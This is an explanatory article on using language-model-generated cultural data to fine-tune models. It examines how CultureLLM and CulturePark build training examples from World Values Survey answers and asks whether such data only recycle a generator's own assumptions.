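# Cultural training data written by language models, and the risk of circularity

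## What is synthetic cultural data, and what would make it circular?

Synthetic cultural data are norms, opinions, dialogues or question-answer pairs about a culture, written wholly or partly by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers use them to train language models on cultures that ordinary training text covers poorly. The two best-known methods, CultureLLM and CulturePark, date from 2024. In any such method, the model that writes the data has already learned some accurate and some inaccurate things about the culture, and training on its text may only pass these on.

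### One training example

The World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of values and beliefs, asks people how far they agree with the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." In Jordan in 2014, 982 of the 1,195 people who answered agreed strongly, according to *World Values Survey 2014, Wave 6* (2021) in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue. Another 187 agreed, and 26 disagreed or strongly disagreed. With the options numbered from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the mean is 1.21, so the average Jordanian answer is closest to "strongly agree".

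*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) turns answers of this kind into training text. Language models play characters from different cultures who discuss a survey statement, and the method then condenses the discussion into short examples. One example for Arabic culture pairs the statement about parents with the answer "Strongly agree" and a reason: "I believe that pleasing parents and elders is a sign of respect and love."

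People supplied the statement and the answer, but a model generated the reason. The survey has no question about why respondents want to make their parents proud, so the sentence about respect and love did not come from a respondent. Many Jordanians might well say something like it, but the data don't show whether they would.

The statement with its survey answer is the *seed*, the item a generation method starts from. The *generator* is the language model that writes the synthetic data. The *trained model* learns from these data through *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. One model can fill both roles. In CulturePark's main version, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to write the dialogues and also fine-tuned it.

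The statement about parents measures a *value*, a general conviction about what matters in life. A *social norm* is a more specific, shared expectation about how people behave, or ought to behave, in a given situation, such as who speaks first when elders are present. Generators easily turn one into the other. In a sample dialogue from Li and colleagues, the Arabic character first wants to make his parents proud, then describes parents as the utmost authority and meeting their expectations as a duty. The survey answer supports the value, but the model added the duty.

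### The World Values Survey

Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has since questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The survey covers adults who live in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language, and most interviews take place face to face. The 2017–2022 wave set an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. National teams translate an English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second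 language.

A typical item is a short statement with fixed answer options. The World Values Survey questionnaire instructs interviewers to read each item exactly as written, without clarifying it, and to explain that no answer is right or wrong. The items next to the parents statement ask whether children suffer when a mother works for pay and whether men make better political leaders than women. Such items provide good evidence about opinions but very little about how to greet a guest, mourn a relative or refuse a gift.

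A national average also leaves out the spread of answers. In unweighted counts from IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 29.7% of US respondents in 2017 agreed strongly with the parents statement, 49.9% agreed and 20% disagreed to some degree. The mean is about 1.93, close to "agree". A training example based on that mean presents an American who agrees, so the data leave out the one in five who disagree.

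*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) also averages across countries. It defines cultures by their main spoken language and uses the mean of Jordan and Iraq as the "Arabic" answer, after a manual check that the countries' answers are consistent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that language is only part of culture, but they chose it partly because most of the available tests are sorted by language. Averaging probably loses little for the parents statement. Iraq's mean was 1.39 in 2013 (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2013, Wave 6*, 2021), and in Egypt, which is not part of the average, 84% agreed strongly in 2018 (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023). The Jordanian and Iraqi figures come from the wave before the one that CultureLLM used. The countries may still differ on elections or policing, which the survey also covers.

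### Why researchers turned to generated data

Language models first learn from very large bodies of text dominated by English. According to *C-Mining* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models therefore miss local knowledge and often impose the norms of dominant cultures on local situations.

The obvious remedy is to ask people, but that is expensive. The Policy Institute at King's reports that the Economic and Social Research Council gave £1 million for the next UK wave of the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning one CultureLLM model costs about $6, according to Li and colleagues. That figure is not directly comparable, because the model reuses answers that survey organisations had already paid to collect, but the difference in cost still explains much of the appeal of synthetic data.

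Researchers have gathered existing cultural text from Wikipedia, TikTok and Reddit instead of collecting new answers, but a community that writes little online leaves little to gather. This shortage also affects the generation methods meant to remedy it. In CulturePark, Li and colleagues list as a limitation that they worked mostly on cultures with plentiful data, because they could not find enough material on the others for training and evaluation.

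Two other methods don't use synthetic data. A user can instruct a model to answer as a Korean would, which is cheap but works only to the extent that the model knows about Korea. A developer can train a model at length on native-language text, which takes a lot of text and a large computing budget. The papers on CultureLLM and CulturePark both present fine-tuning on generated data as the affordable alternative.

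### Where circularity can enter

Training or testing a model on a culture is circular when the material comes from a model's existing beliefs about that culture. "Beliefs" here means whatever a model's output implies about a culture, whether or not the model has an inner life. These beliefs can enter through the cultural answers, through the elaboration and filtering of those answers, or through the test. A method that guards against one of these routes may still be open to the others.

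Synthetic cultural data is most clearly circular when the generator supplies the cultural answer. Suppose a researcher has no survey, asks a model what Jordanians think about making their parents proud, and trains a model on the reply. If the reply is wrong, nothing in the data contradicts it. Li and colleagues designed CultureLLM to avoid this. They keep the survey's answers fixed and use the generator only to reword the questions, because a culturally biased model could produce erroneous data if prompted directly for cultural content.

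The choice of topics also matters. Zeng and colleagues argue that when a model picks the seed topics, it favours the most visible symbols of a culture and overlooks subtler local material. They think even good seeds may not be enough, because a generator that expands them at length tends to drift back towards Western perspectives. They call this risk a "self-reinforcing loop".

A model may also supply the elaboration or the filter while people supply the answer. The reason about respect and love is an elaboration. CulturePark filters such material before training. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, extracts the Arabic character's opinions from the dialogue, and an automated check then sorts them by whether they fit the seed, contradict it or are unrelated to it. The method rewrites and rechecks contradictory opinions and drops unrelated ones. Li and colleagues call this step factual verification,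 but the seed holds only a statement and the words "strongly agree". The check can therefore catch an Arabic character who scorns his parents' approval, but it cannot distinguish a reason that Jordanians actually give from one that a model made up.

Finally, a language model may write the test questions or grade the answers. A model that scores answers or filters data in place of people is called a *model judge*. For one evaluation of CultureLLM, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 65 open-ended questions and used Gemini Pro, a Google model, as the judge. They avoided GPT-4 as the judge because it might prefer text from its own family of models. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not protect against biases the two models share. If both associate Arab families with obedience, the judge will reward an answer that emphasises obedience, even if people in Amman would disagree with it.

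Training can be circular even when one model generates the data and a different model is fine-tuned on it. Two models that learned from largely the same English text can make the same mistakes about Jordan, so using separate models is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

### Stereotypes and gaps

A *stereotype* is an oversimplified picture of a group that someone applies to all its members. The sample dialogue in CulturePark probably contains one about Americans. Lily, the English-speaking character, says she is American and responds to the statement about parents by saying that personal fulfilment and happiness should be the main goals in life. She adds that Western culture encourages people to follow their dreams. Yet about four in five American respondents told the WVS that making their parents proud had been one of their main goals. Some Americans surely share Lily's opinion, but she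 presents it as the outlook of a whole culture. Her lines are left out of the Arabic training examples because Li and colleagues keep only the opinions of the character from the target culture, but the same kind of generator also writes the Arabic character's lines.

A *gap* is something about a culture that the generator cannot write because it has not learned it. Zeng and colleagues give the Chinese word *jianghu*, which stands for a particular social and moral order in ancient China, as an example of a concept with no close counterpart in other languages. *Jianghu* is famous enough to appear many times in models' training text, but a similar term used only in one valley may never have appeared there.

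Stereotypes and gaps need different remedies. A reader from the culture can see a stereotype in the text and strike it out, a researcher can compare it with survey figures, and examples that include the dissenting fifth of Americans can correct it without any new facts. A gap can't be struck out, because every sentence in a dataset may be true while the dataset still omits, for example, how people in one region settle a quarrel. More text from the same generator makes the dataset larger without filling the gap. Filling it requires *outside information*, which is anything in the data that did not come from a model, such as survey answers, native-language texts, or human corrections.

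When a language model hasn't learned a local norm, it usually substitutes a more familiar one, and the result is often a stereotype. The substitution reads as smoothly as the text around it.

### Two hypotheses

Zeng and colleagues think the quality of the seeds determines whether synthetic data bring a model closer to an underrepresented culture or merely amplify the model's existing biases. These two outcomes can serve as rival hypotheses about the training as a whole.

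The hopeful hypothesis is that training on synthetic cultural data brings out or adds real cultural knowledge. Knowledge that can be brought out is *latent*, meaning that a model holds it but does not use it without a suitable prompt or further training. Researchers disagree about how much latent cultural knowledge models have. Some hold that models already know enough about all cultures and need only the right prompt. Li and colleagues reply in CultureLLM that models lack this knowledge for cultures that are poorly represented in the training text.

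These versions of the hopeful hypothesis predict different things. If training brings out latent knowledge, a careful prompt should achieve much of the same gain, the trained model should improve even on subjects absent from the seeds, and the gain should be smaller for cultures about which the model has the least latent knowledge. If training adds knowledge, the gain should depend on the outside information, so true survey answers should work better than scrambled ones, and poorly documented cultures should benefit too. Under both versions, the trained model's answers should move closer to what people in the culture say, and the improvement should appear on tests those people wrote.

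The sceptical hypothesis is that training mostly reproduces the generator's existing assumptions about a culture. If so, the trained model should give the generator's answer where the generator and local people disagree. Its answers for a given culture should become more alike, and minority opinions should appear less often. Two generators that start from the same seeds should produce noticeably different descriptions of a country such as Jordan. Scores should rise on tests that a model wrote or judged, but rise less, or even fall, on tests by local people. Some of the generator's biases should also reappear in the trained model, perhaps in stronger form, which is called *bias inheritance*.

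Both hypotheses can be partly true of a single training example, because the answer may contain real information while the reason beside it contains none. It is easy to pick a question that cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. A model that links Arab families with respect for parents would guess "strongly agree" for Jordan without any survey, so training on its guess would teach the same thing as training on the survey answer. The informative questions are those on which the familiar picture of a culture is wrong. Lily's reply suggests that the parents statement is such a question when put to Americans.

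## How does CultureLLM turn 50 survey questions into training data?

CultureLLM takes its cultural answers from people and uses GPT-4 only to reword the questions. Li and colleagues presented the method in 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They trained GPT-3.5 on the resulting data, so the main results are for a model that newer ones have long overtaken. They trained one model for each of nine cultures (Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and a tenth, CultureLLM-One, on all nine sets of answers together.

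CultureLLM starts from opinions because of attitude-behaviour consistency theory, which it takes from a 1981 paper by Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. The theory holds that people's opinions agree with their behaviour. If so, a model that learns what people in Turkey think about religion or working mothers might also get better at judging which remarks they would find offensive.

### Choosing the questions

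The 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey has 294 questions, from which Li and colleagues picked 50 by hand. They wanted questions that covered many topics and that a language model could answer clearly. They consulted several cultural experts and some language models, and kept the questions on which both had "the same confidence", but they don't explain how they measured confidence. However they measured it, models influenced the choice of topics, which is one way circularity can enter. A question that is hard for models to answer was probably less likely to be picked, but it may be the kind they most need to learn.

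The 50 questions are spread unevenly across seven topics: social values, migration, security, science and technology, religious values, ethical values, and politics. Nine questions are about how elections are conducted, eight about the effects of immigration, and seven about crime or disorder in the respondent's neighbourhood, but only two are about religion. *Self-Alignment* (2024), which uses the same survey wave for a prompting method, lists 13 categories of question. CultureLLM's topics leave out several of these, including happiness, trust, corruption and economic values.

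Some of the chosen questions, such as how often robberies occur in the neighbourhood and how often voters are bribed, aren't about values. The average Korean answer about robberies can teach a model how safe Koreans think their streets are, but little about how they think people should behave.

Li and colleagues then rewrote each item as a multiple-choice question. For example, they turned the statement about making one's parents proud into a request to choose exactly one of the four numbered options.

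### From 50 questions to 500 examples

Fifty examples are too few for good fine-tuning, in the researchers' view. The easy way to get more would be to ask GPT-4 for them, but Li and colleagues warn against generating cultural data directly. Besides the risk of errors from the model's own cultural bias, they expect mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing near-copies of a few outputs. Their alternative can be written compactly. Let $x_j$ be the $j$-th survey question and $y_j^d$ the answer to it in culture $d$. The seeds for that culture are

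$$\mathcal{D}_d = \{(x_j, y_j^d)\}_{j=1}^{n}, \qquad n = 50,$$

and the generation method $g$ turns them into the augmented set

$$\mathcal{D}'_d = g(\mathcal{D}_d) = \{(x'_j, y_j^d)\}_{j=1}^{n'}.$$

CultureLLM changes only the question, from $x$ to $x'$, and keeps the answer $y$ that the survey recorded. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, $y$ is "disagree" in the English set and "strongly agree" in the Arabic set, however GPT-4 words the question.

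Fine-tuning then looks for the model $f^\star$ with the smallest average error on the original and reworded questions together. In the notation of the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues,

$$f^\star = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x_j), y_j^d) + \ell(f(x'_j), y_j^d)\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the survey answer. CultureLLM-One sees the same question with up to nine different answers, so each example for it begins with a line such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well."

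The rewording itself has two stages. GPT-4 first receives a survey question and writes several sentences with the same meaning but a different structure. A filter then compares each new sentence with the original. It uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google, to turn both sentences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar uses close together. If $z$ and $z'$ are the two embeddings, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

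$$\cos(z, z') = \frac{z \cdot z'}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z' \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The filter keeps a sentence only if the cosine is above 0.8.

At the end of the first stage, CultureLLM turns the sentences into templates. A standard language-processing toolkit marks the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that could be swapped, and CultureLLM replaces them with blanks. One template for the parents statement has four blanks, including one for what the speaker hopes to bring to the parents. In the second stage, GPT-4 suggests synonyms that fit the context, a program inserts some of them at random, and the similarity filter runs again.

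Li and colleagues kept $k = 5$ templates per question and made $m = 2$ finished examples from each template, so the count is

$$n' = m \times n \times k = 2 \times 50 \times 5 = 500.$$

Each culture has 550 training examples, including the 50 seeds. Every survey answer appears in eleven of them, once with the original question and ten times with a reworded version.

### How "pride" became "vanity"

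Keeping the answer fixed is only sound if the new question means the same as the old one, and an example Li and colleagues use to illustrate the method shows how this can fail. One paraphrase of the parents statement passed the filter with "pride" changed to "vanity", so that the goal became "to bring vanity to my parents". One of the finished examples uses "pride" again, but another is about "the hope to bring vanity to my parents".

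"Vain" is a synonym of "proud" only when "proud" means conceited. Interviewers asked people in Jordan and Iraq about making their parents proud, but the reworded example attaches their answer to a statement about making their parents vain. If that answer is "strongly agree", the model learns that Arabs strongly agree with a statement that no Arab respondent heard.

The filter probably missed the change because it compares whole sentences. The rest of the sentence was still about parents and life goals, so one bad word would have moved the embedding only a little. Li and colleagues also say they checked GPT-4's sentences and synonyms by hand, but the example remained. The survey's own interviewers are not allowed to change any of the wording.

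Errors like "vanity" are language mistakes rather than stereotypes, and they would spoil the examples for Germany and Jordan in the same way. A culturally loaded paraphrase could do more damage. If GPT-4 reworded "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents" as a statement about obedience, the survey answer would then apply to a different value, and the similarity score might hardly change.

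### What the fixed answers protect

Even so, the circularity in CultureLLM is limited. GPT-4 supplies only the wording and cannot add a reason, a custom or an opinion, so a different generator would change the wording of the dataset but not the answers. In CulturePark, by contrast, the model characters supply their own reasons and opinions.

CultureLLM gets very little information about each culture from the survey. If every question had four options, one answer would carry at most two bits, and 50 answers at most 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters. The rewordings add none, because they repeat the same answers. The full survey contains far more information. *WorldValuesBench*, a test built from it, uses the answers of 94,728 participants to hundreds of questions. When the trained model has to judge an Arabic insult, nearly all the knowledge it needs must already have been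 in GPT-3.5.

The 50 answers are also averages. Suppose half a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees. The mean is 2.5, midway between "agree" and "disagree", though nobody chose either. The Spanish answers average Mexico and Argentina, and the Arabic answers average Jordan and Iraq. In the first version of the paper, from February 2024, Li and colleagues list as a limitation that using a few representative countries "might also bring bias". The final version drops this from its limitations, though an appendix proposes separate models for countries whose answers diverge widely. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), an independent study, found that training on the survey alone can make a model's representations of different cultures more alike.

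Language is another weak point. Jordanians answered the survey in Arabic, but the Arabic version of CultureLLM learned their answers from English rewordings of the questions and then had to apply them to Arabic text. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on translations of the English data into the local languages. It did worse than when fine-tuned on the English originals, which they attributed to its stronger English. Because the local-language data was translated, the comparison doesn't show how the model would have done with text that native speakers wrote.

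### Results on offensive language, hate speech and spam

Most of the evidence for CultureLLM comes from 59 existing test sets with 68,607 items in nine languages. The model reads a post or message and labels it, for example, as "offensive" or "not offensive". Other labels concern hate speech, threats, abuse, toxicity, bias, stance and spam. Li and colleagues call these tests "content moderation tasks" on their conference slides.

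One advantage of these tests is that human annotators labelled most of the posts, so the scores don't depend on a model's idea of the culture. What people find offensive also differs between cultures, so there is some reason to expect cultural knowledge to help. It is less clear why it would help with spam, which is what one of the Turkish sets tests. Some sets don't come from the culture they represent. Three of the six Korean tests, the ones for abusive language, consist of English posts from Reddit and Twitter.

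The score is mostly macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines the share of the model's choices that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds, and it averages the results over the labels. Li and colleagues report that the culture-specific models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and performed about as well as GPT-4. These percentages appear to be absolute differences in F1, so 8.1% would mean 0.081. In an extra experiment on Greek, for example, the reported gain of 5.6% is the average of a rise from 0.477 to 0.520 on one test and from 0.377 to 0.446 on another.

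CultureLLM-One gained about half as much, a little over 4 points. The researchers think data from different cultures may have become mixed up in it. The table compares its scores with GPT-3.5's. The last column is from a separate test of the culture-specific models on open-ended questions. It shows the number of times a judge preferred the trained model's answer minus the number of times it preferred GPT-3.5's.

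| Culture | GPT-3.5, mean F1 | CultureLLM-One, mean F1 | Change | Culture-specific model: net wins on 65 open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.517 | 0.583 | +0.066 | +14 |
| Bengali | 0.567 | 0.597 | +0.030 | +24 |
| Chinese | 0.448 | 0.536 | +0.088 | +14 |
| English | 0.526 | 0.589 | +0.063 | +32 |
| German | 0.609 | 0.662 | +0.053 | +30 |
| Korean | 0.642 | 0.571 | −0.071 | +40 |
| Portuguese | 0.593 | 0.627 | +0.034 | +37 |
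| Spanish | 0.517 | 0.596 | +0.079 | +14 |
| Turkish | 0.587 | 0.609 | +0.022 | −4 |

Korean stands out because CultureLLM-One did worse on it than GPT-3.5, and even the model trained only on Korean answers averaged 0.646, against 0.642 for GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen too little of Korean culture. GPT-3.5's Korean score is poor evidence against this, even though it was the model's highest for any of the nine cultures, because half of the Korean tests are in English.

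Apart from Korean, the smallest gains are for Turkish, Bengali and Portuguese. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out latent knowledge, since GPT-3.5 presumably had less latent knowledge for Turkish and Bengali than for Chinese or Spanish. The evidence is weak because each culture has a different mix of tests.

Li and colleagues also compared CultureLLM with a version of GPT-3.5 that received background text from Wikipedia in its prompt, and reported that CultureLLM scored 7.94 points higher. But the background text was very general, and it often didn't match the cultures in the seeds and tests. The Spanish text describes the culture of Spain, while the Spanish seeds come from Mexico and Argentina and many of the tests come from Latin America. The Portuguese text covers Portugal's Roman and Visigothic past, while the tests use Brazilian comments. A prompt that listed the 50 survey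 answers would have been a fairer comparison.

### Where the gain might come from

Li and colleagues tested which step mattered with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method and measures the effect. Fine-tuning on the 50 seeds alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, including the Korean ones. Adding GPT-4's paraphrases improved most results, and the full method, which also replaces words with synonyms, did best.

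The generated text therefore helped, but it can't have added cultural facts, because the answers stayed the same. Ten rewordings may have taught the model the 50 answers more reliably. Li and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They argue that language models are sensitive to the style of a prompt, so varied wording makes what they learn more robust.

The researchers tried 0, 100, 500 and 1,000 generated examples. Performance on most tasks rose up to 500, then fell on all tasks at 1,000. They suspect overfitting, in which a model learns the particular examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The set of 500 also scored best on two measures of variety. One of them, diversity gain, is the average distance between each generated example and the nearest seed. A high value is good if the meaning stays the same, but the value also rises when the meaning drifts, for example from pride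 to vanity.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to culture, is that CultureLLM learned to give definite answers. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 often gave several perspectives and called for respect, and sometimes replied that it could not judge a sentence without context. CultureLLM usually gave a clear opinion. Every training example required it to pick one option from a list, as the classification tests do. If a hedged reply counts as an error, giving definite answers can be enough to raise a model's score.

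Results on an open model, Llama-2-70b, strengthen this suspicion. Its mean F1 on the cultural tests rose from 0.391 to 0.409, a much smaller gain than with GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested these models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of general language and reasoning tasks, to check that the training hadn't damaged other abilities. The average rose from 51.2 to 53.3. Training on answers about immigration and elections thus raised the reasoning score by about two points, roughly as much as it raised the cultural scores, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. The model trained on American answers got worse at reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest a latent relation between cultural data and general ability, but practice at answering multiple-choice questions would also explain the pattern.

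Training GPT-3.5 on the same 500 questions with scrambled answers, or with another country's answers, could separate these explanations, but the ablation does not include this simple control. If the Arabic scores still rose just as much, the survey answers would not be the cause.

An appendix addresses the link between the survey and the tests, and the main text cites it as showing that the improvement "does not come from the seed data in WVS". Taken literally, that would count against the method, since the seeds are its only source of cultural information. Li and colleagues may mean that the tests do not repeat the survey questions, which is true. But the appendix reports no correlation or other measurement. It describes how survey data might help with each task, for example by revealing how far a society tolerates offensive language or how much it values privacy. These are reasons to expect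 the seeds to affect performance on the tests.

### What the human raters and the model judge assessed

Li and colleagues used human raters in one check of the generated data. They hired 50 students or graduates with strong English, aged 22 to 26, to score 100 pairs of a seed and its rewording from 1 to 5 for similarity in meaning. The average was 4.60, which supports the claim that most paraphrases are sound. GPT-4, which had written the rewordings, rated the pairs at 4.99, and Gemini Pro rated them at 4.93. The paper's headline figure for similarity, above 96.5%, averages all three scores. The human score alone is 92% of the maximum.

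The raters judged whether two English sentences had the same meaning, which required no knowledge of Jordan or Bangladesh. Nobody asked them whether a survey answer still fit its reworded question or accurately described the culture.

In the open-ended test, CultureLLM and GPT-3.5 answered 65 questions from GPT-4 on the same seven topics as the seeds. Gemini Pro then chose which answer was "more socially aligned with country culture". The culture-specific models won in eight of the nine cultures and lost narrowly in Turkish. No Korean or Turkish person checked these verdicts, so any bias that the two models share could have affected them. Gemini Pro may also have preferred CultureLLM's directness, since a firm opinion sounds more like the view of a particular culture than a balanced reply does.

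The results of the two kinds of test differ most for Korean. The Korean model was barely better than GPT-3.5 at classifying posts, many of them in English and most of them labelled by people. But it had the largest win of all nine cultures on questions written by GPT-4, with Gemini Pro judging the answers.

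## What does role-play between model characters add in CulturePark?

CultureLLM rewords each survey answer, and Li and colleagues came to see the resulting lack of variety in the data as a weakness. In CulturePark, which they also presented at NeurIPS in 2024, GPT-3.5 plays two characters who discuss the survey question. Their conversation yields reasons, norms and customs that the surveys did not collect. Models trained on this material did well on most of the paper's tests, but the experiments don't show how much the role-play contributed. The paper also doesn't report that people from the cultures checked the reasons.

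### The instructions for Abdul and Lily

In every cross-cultural conversation, the main contact, an American girl named Lily, talks with a delegate from the target culture. Each of the eight cultures has a male and a female delegate, such as Abdul and Fatima for Arabic culture. All the characters speak English because the researchers think language models role-play best in English.

The opening question comes from the WVS or from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US organisation that studies public opinion. For the statement about making one's parents proud, the instructions to GPT-3.5 include the survey answer for Abdul, "strongly agree", and require everything he says to be consistent with it. Li and colleagues call this *self-calibration*, although the correction comes from the survey rather than from the model.

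Lily gets no survey answer. One version of the instructions tells her to conform to "his culture", probably a slip for "her culture", and another doesn't mention her views. GPT-3.5 therefore makes up the American opinion, which may be why Lily ranks personal fulfilment above a goal that about four in five American respondents shared.

*Self-guidance* prompts keep the conversation from becoming repetitive. One asks whether anything in the character's culture relates to the problem. Another asks Abdul whether he agrees with Lily and requests more reasons. The first relies on GPT-3.5 to supply the cultural content itself, a kind of request that CultureLLM avoided because of the risk of errors.

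### Abdul without the survey answer

Li and colleagues also show a conversation without self-calibration. The question is whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, and the survey answer for Arabic culture is "strongly agree". With that answer in his instructions, Abdul calls the mother the traditional caregiver and warns that her children will lack emotional support. Without it, he argues that a working mother can be good for her children because she brings in money and shows her daughters the importance of independence. He mentions only later that his culture often expects women to put caregiving first, and adds that this is changing.

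The paper's own example shows that GPT-3.5's portrayal of Arabs can differ from what Arabs told the survey. It is a single example that the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But in this case an Arab name and a role were not enough to produce the typical Arab answer, since GPT-3.5 gave Abdul much the same opinion as Lily.

Self-calibration corrects the average answer but, like CultureLLM's fixed answers, leaves out dissent. Some Arabs surely approve of working mothers, and the uncalibrated Abdul sounds like one of them when he says that education and economic need have brought more women into work. No Arab character can approve of working mothers under self-calibration.

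The two conversations also show that GPT-3.5 can argue fluently for either answer, so its arguments are weak evidence of what Arab parents think.

### From 4,100 survey answers to 41,000 examples

After GPT-4 extracts the delegate's opinions and the automated check compares them with the seed, CulturePark's last step is to remove near-duplicates. An OpenAI model turns each opinion into an embedding, and a standard method called K-means uses the embeddings to group similar opinions into at most ten clusters. CulturePark keeps one randomly chosen opinion from each cluster and attaches it to the survey question and answer.

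CulturePark expands its 4,100 seeds into 41,000 examples, ten per seed in every culture. The number of seeds ranges from 250 for Chinese culture to 650 for Bengali. CultureLLM used 50 per culture, so CulturePark's models learn from at least five times as many survey answers. These extra answers, rather than the role-play, could explain a higher score than CultureLLM's.

The example about parents has parts of different origin:

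| Part of the example | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" | Survey |
| Stance | "Strongly agree" | Survey answers, reduced to one answer per culture |
| Reason | Pleasing one's parents is a sign of respect and love | GPT-3.5, playing Abdul |
| Final wording of the reason | A short sentence in place of a long speech | GPT-4 |
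| Check | Whether the reason fits "strongly agree" | Automated comparison with the seed |

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the dialogue material by topic, and it classed about 60% as beliefs, 30% as norms and 11% as customs. Opinion surveys barely cover norms and customs, which make up about two fifths of the material, so GPT-3.5 must have supplied most of that part.

Some of what role-play adds is accurate. One extracted opinion is that Arabs emphasise *Sabr*, which GPT-3.5's output defines as resilience, a positive attitude and faith in difficult times. Sabr is a real Islamic ideal, usually translated as patience, and the question about parents doesn't mention it, so here the role-play brought out latent knowledge. But GPT-3.5 also supplied the link between Sabr and making one's parents proud, and the survey can't show whether Arab families make that link.

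The paper's diagram shows the sentence about Sabr among the opinions GPT-4 extracted, but not among those left after the check. The check may have dropped it as unrelated to the seed. If so, it removed the most distinctively Arab item and kept general remarks about gratitude and respect for parents. The check depends only on how well a reason seems to fit "strongly agree", so a stereotype passes easily, but an unusual, true reason may be rejected as irrelevant.

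### Results on content moderation

The main tests are again content moderation tasks, with 48,895 items in 41 test sets covering eight cultures. Li and colleagues report that their models beat GPT-4 in five cultures and came close in the other three, although the much weaker GPT-3.5 had written the dialogues. When GPT-4 wrote them, the trained models did only slightly better. If the reasons in the dialogues contained much new cultural knowledge, using GPT-4 should probably have helped more.

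GPT-3.5 also did better when fine-tuned on CulturePark's data than on CultureBank, a dataset drawn from social media such as TikTok and Reddit. On Korean hate speech, it scored 0.640 with CulturePark and 0.522 with CultureBank, and on Arabic offensive language it scored 0.735 and 0.642. The difference was small on Arabic hate speech (0.558 against 0.540) and on the Korean tests of abusive language (0.647 against 0.635), which consist of English posts. These results favour generated data over real posts, at least for these tasks. But CulturePark's examples also contain survey answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the generated reasons.

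An ablation in four cultures shows how the score changed with each step of the method:

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Opinions from the dialogues | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| The same, after the check against the seed | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| The same, without near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

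The check against the seed raised the score in all four cultures. This is mild evidence that the survey answers matter, since the check brings the text closer to them. But the check also removes irrelevant text, which might raise the score for reasons unrelated to culture.

The ablation has no row for the survey answers without any dialogue, so it can't separate the survey's contribution from GPT-3.5's. The gains also don't track the amount of survey data. Chinese had the fewest seeds and gained 0.244, while Portuguese had 550 and gained 0.010. The Chinese score comes from only two tests, and the trained model did far better on the one for spam (0.854) than on the one for social bias (0.530). As with CultureLLM, practice at giving definite answers would explain a gain on spam better than cultural knowledge would.

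The number of passes through the training data also varied, from two for Korean and Turkish to twelve for Arabic. Li and colleagues adjusted this number "to find the better performance" but don't say which data they measured performance on. If they used the test sets, the scores are somewhat too high.

### Role-play against a list of ten reasons

Li and colleagues compared role-play with the simpler method of asking a model for reasons. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a survey question with its answer and asked for ten reasons to support the answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the lists and tested it on the Chinese, Korean and Turkish tasks. GPT-4's lists worked better than GPT-3.5's, but the role-play data from GPT-3.5 worked better than both.

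The lists also start from survey answers and contain model-written reasons, so a better score for role-play suggests that the conversation adds something. However, the role-play data also went through GPT-4's extraction, the check and the removal of duplicates, and the researchers mention no such treatment for the lists. In the ablation, the last two steps together added 0.056 for Chinese, so some or all of the advantage over the lists might come from the filtering.

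### Hofstede's questionnaire

The second test uses the work of Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures by their scores on a few dimensions. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) explains that Hofstede's original 1980 study drew on employees of a single US company, IBM. The framework now has six dimensions: individualism, power distance, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Power distance, for example, is how much people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power.

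Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), or VSM 2013, has 24 questions on these dimensions, each with answers from 1 to 5. Many are about work. The power distance index (PDI) combines four of them:

$$\text{PDI} = 35(\mu_{07} - \mu_{02}) + 25(\mu_{20} - \mu_{23}) + C_{\text{PDI}}$$

Each $\mu$ is the average answer to one question. Question 7 asks how important it is that a boss consults the respondent, and question 2 asks how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Question 23 asks whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. The constant $C$ shifts the result into the range from 0 to 100 or aligns it with Hofstede's older data.

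Li and colleagues put the 24 questions to their models and measured the distance between the resulting scores $s_d$ and Hofstede's national scores $h_d$ over the six dimensions:

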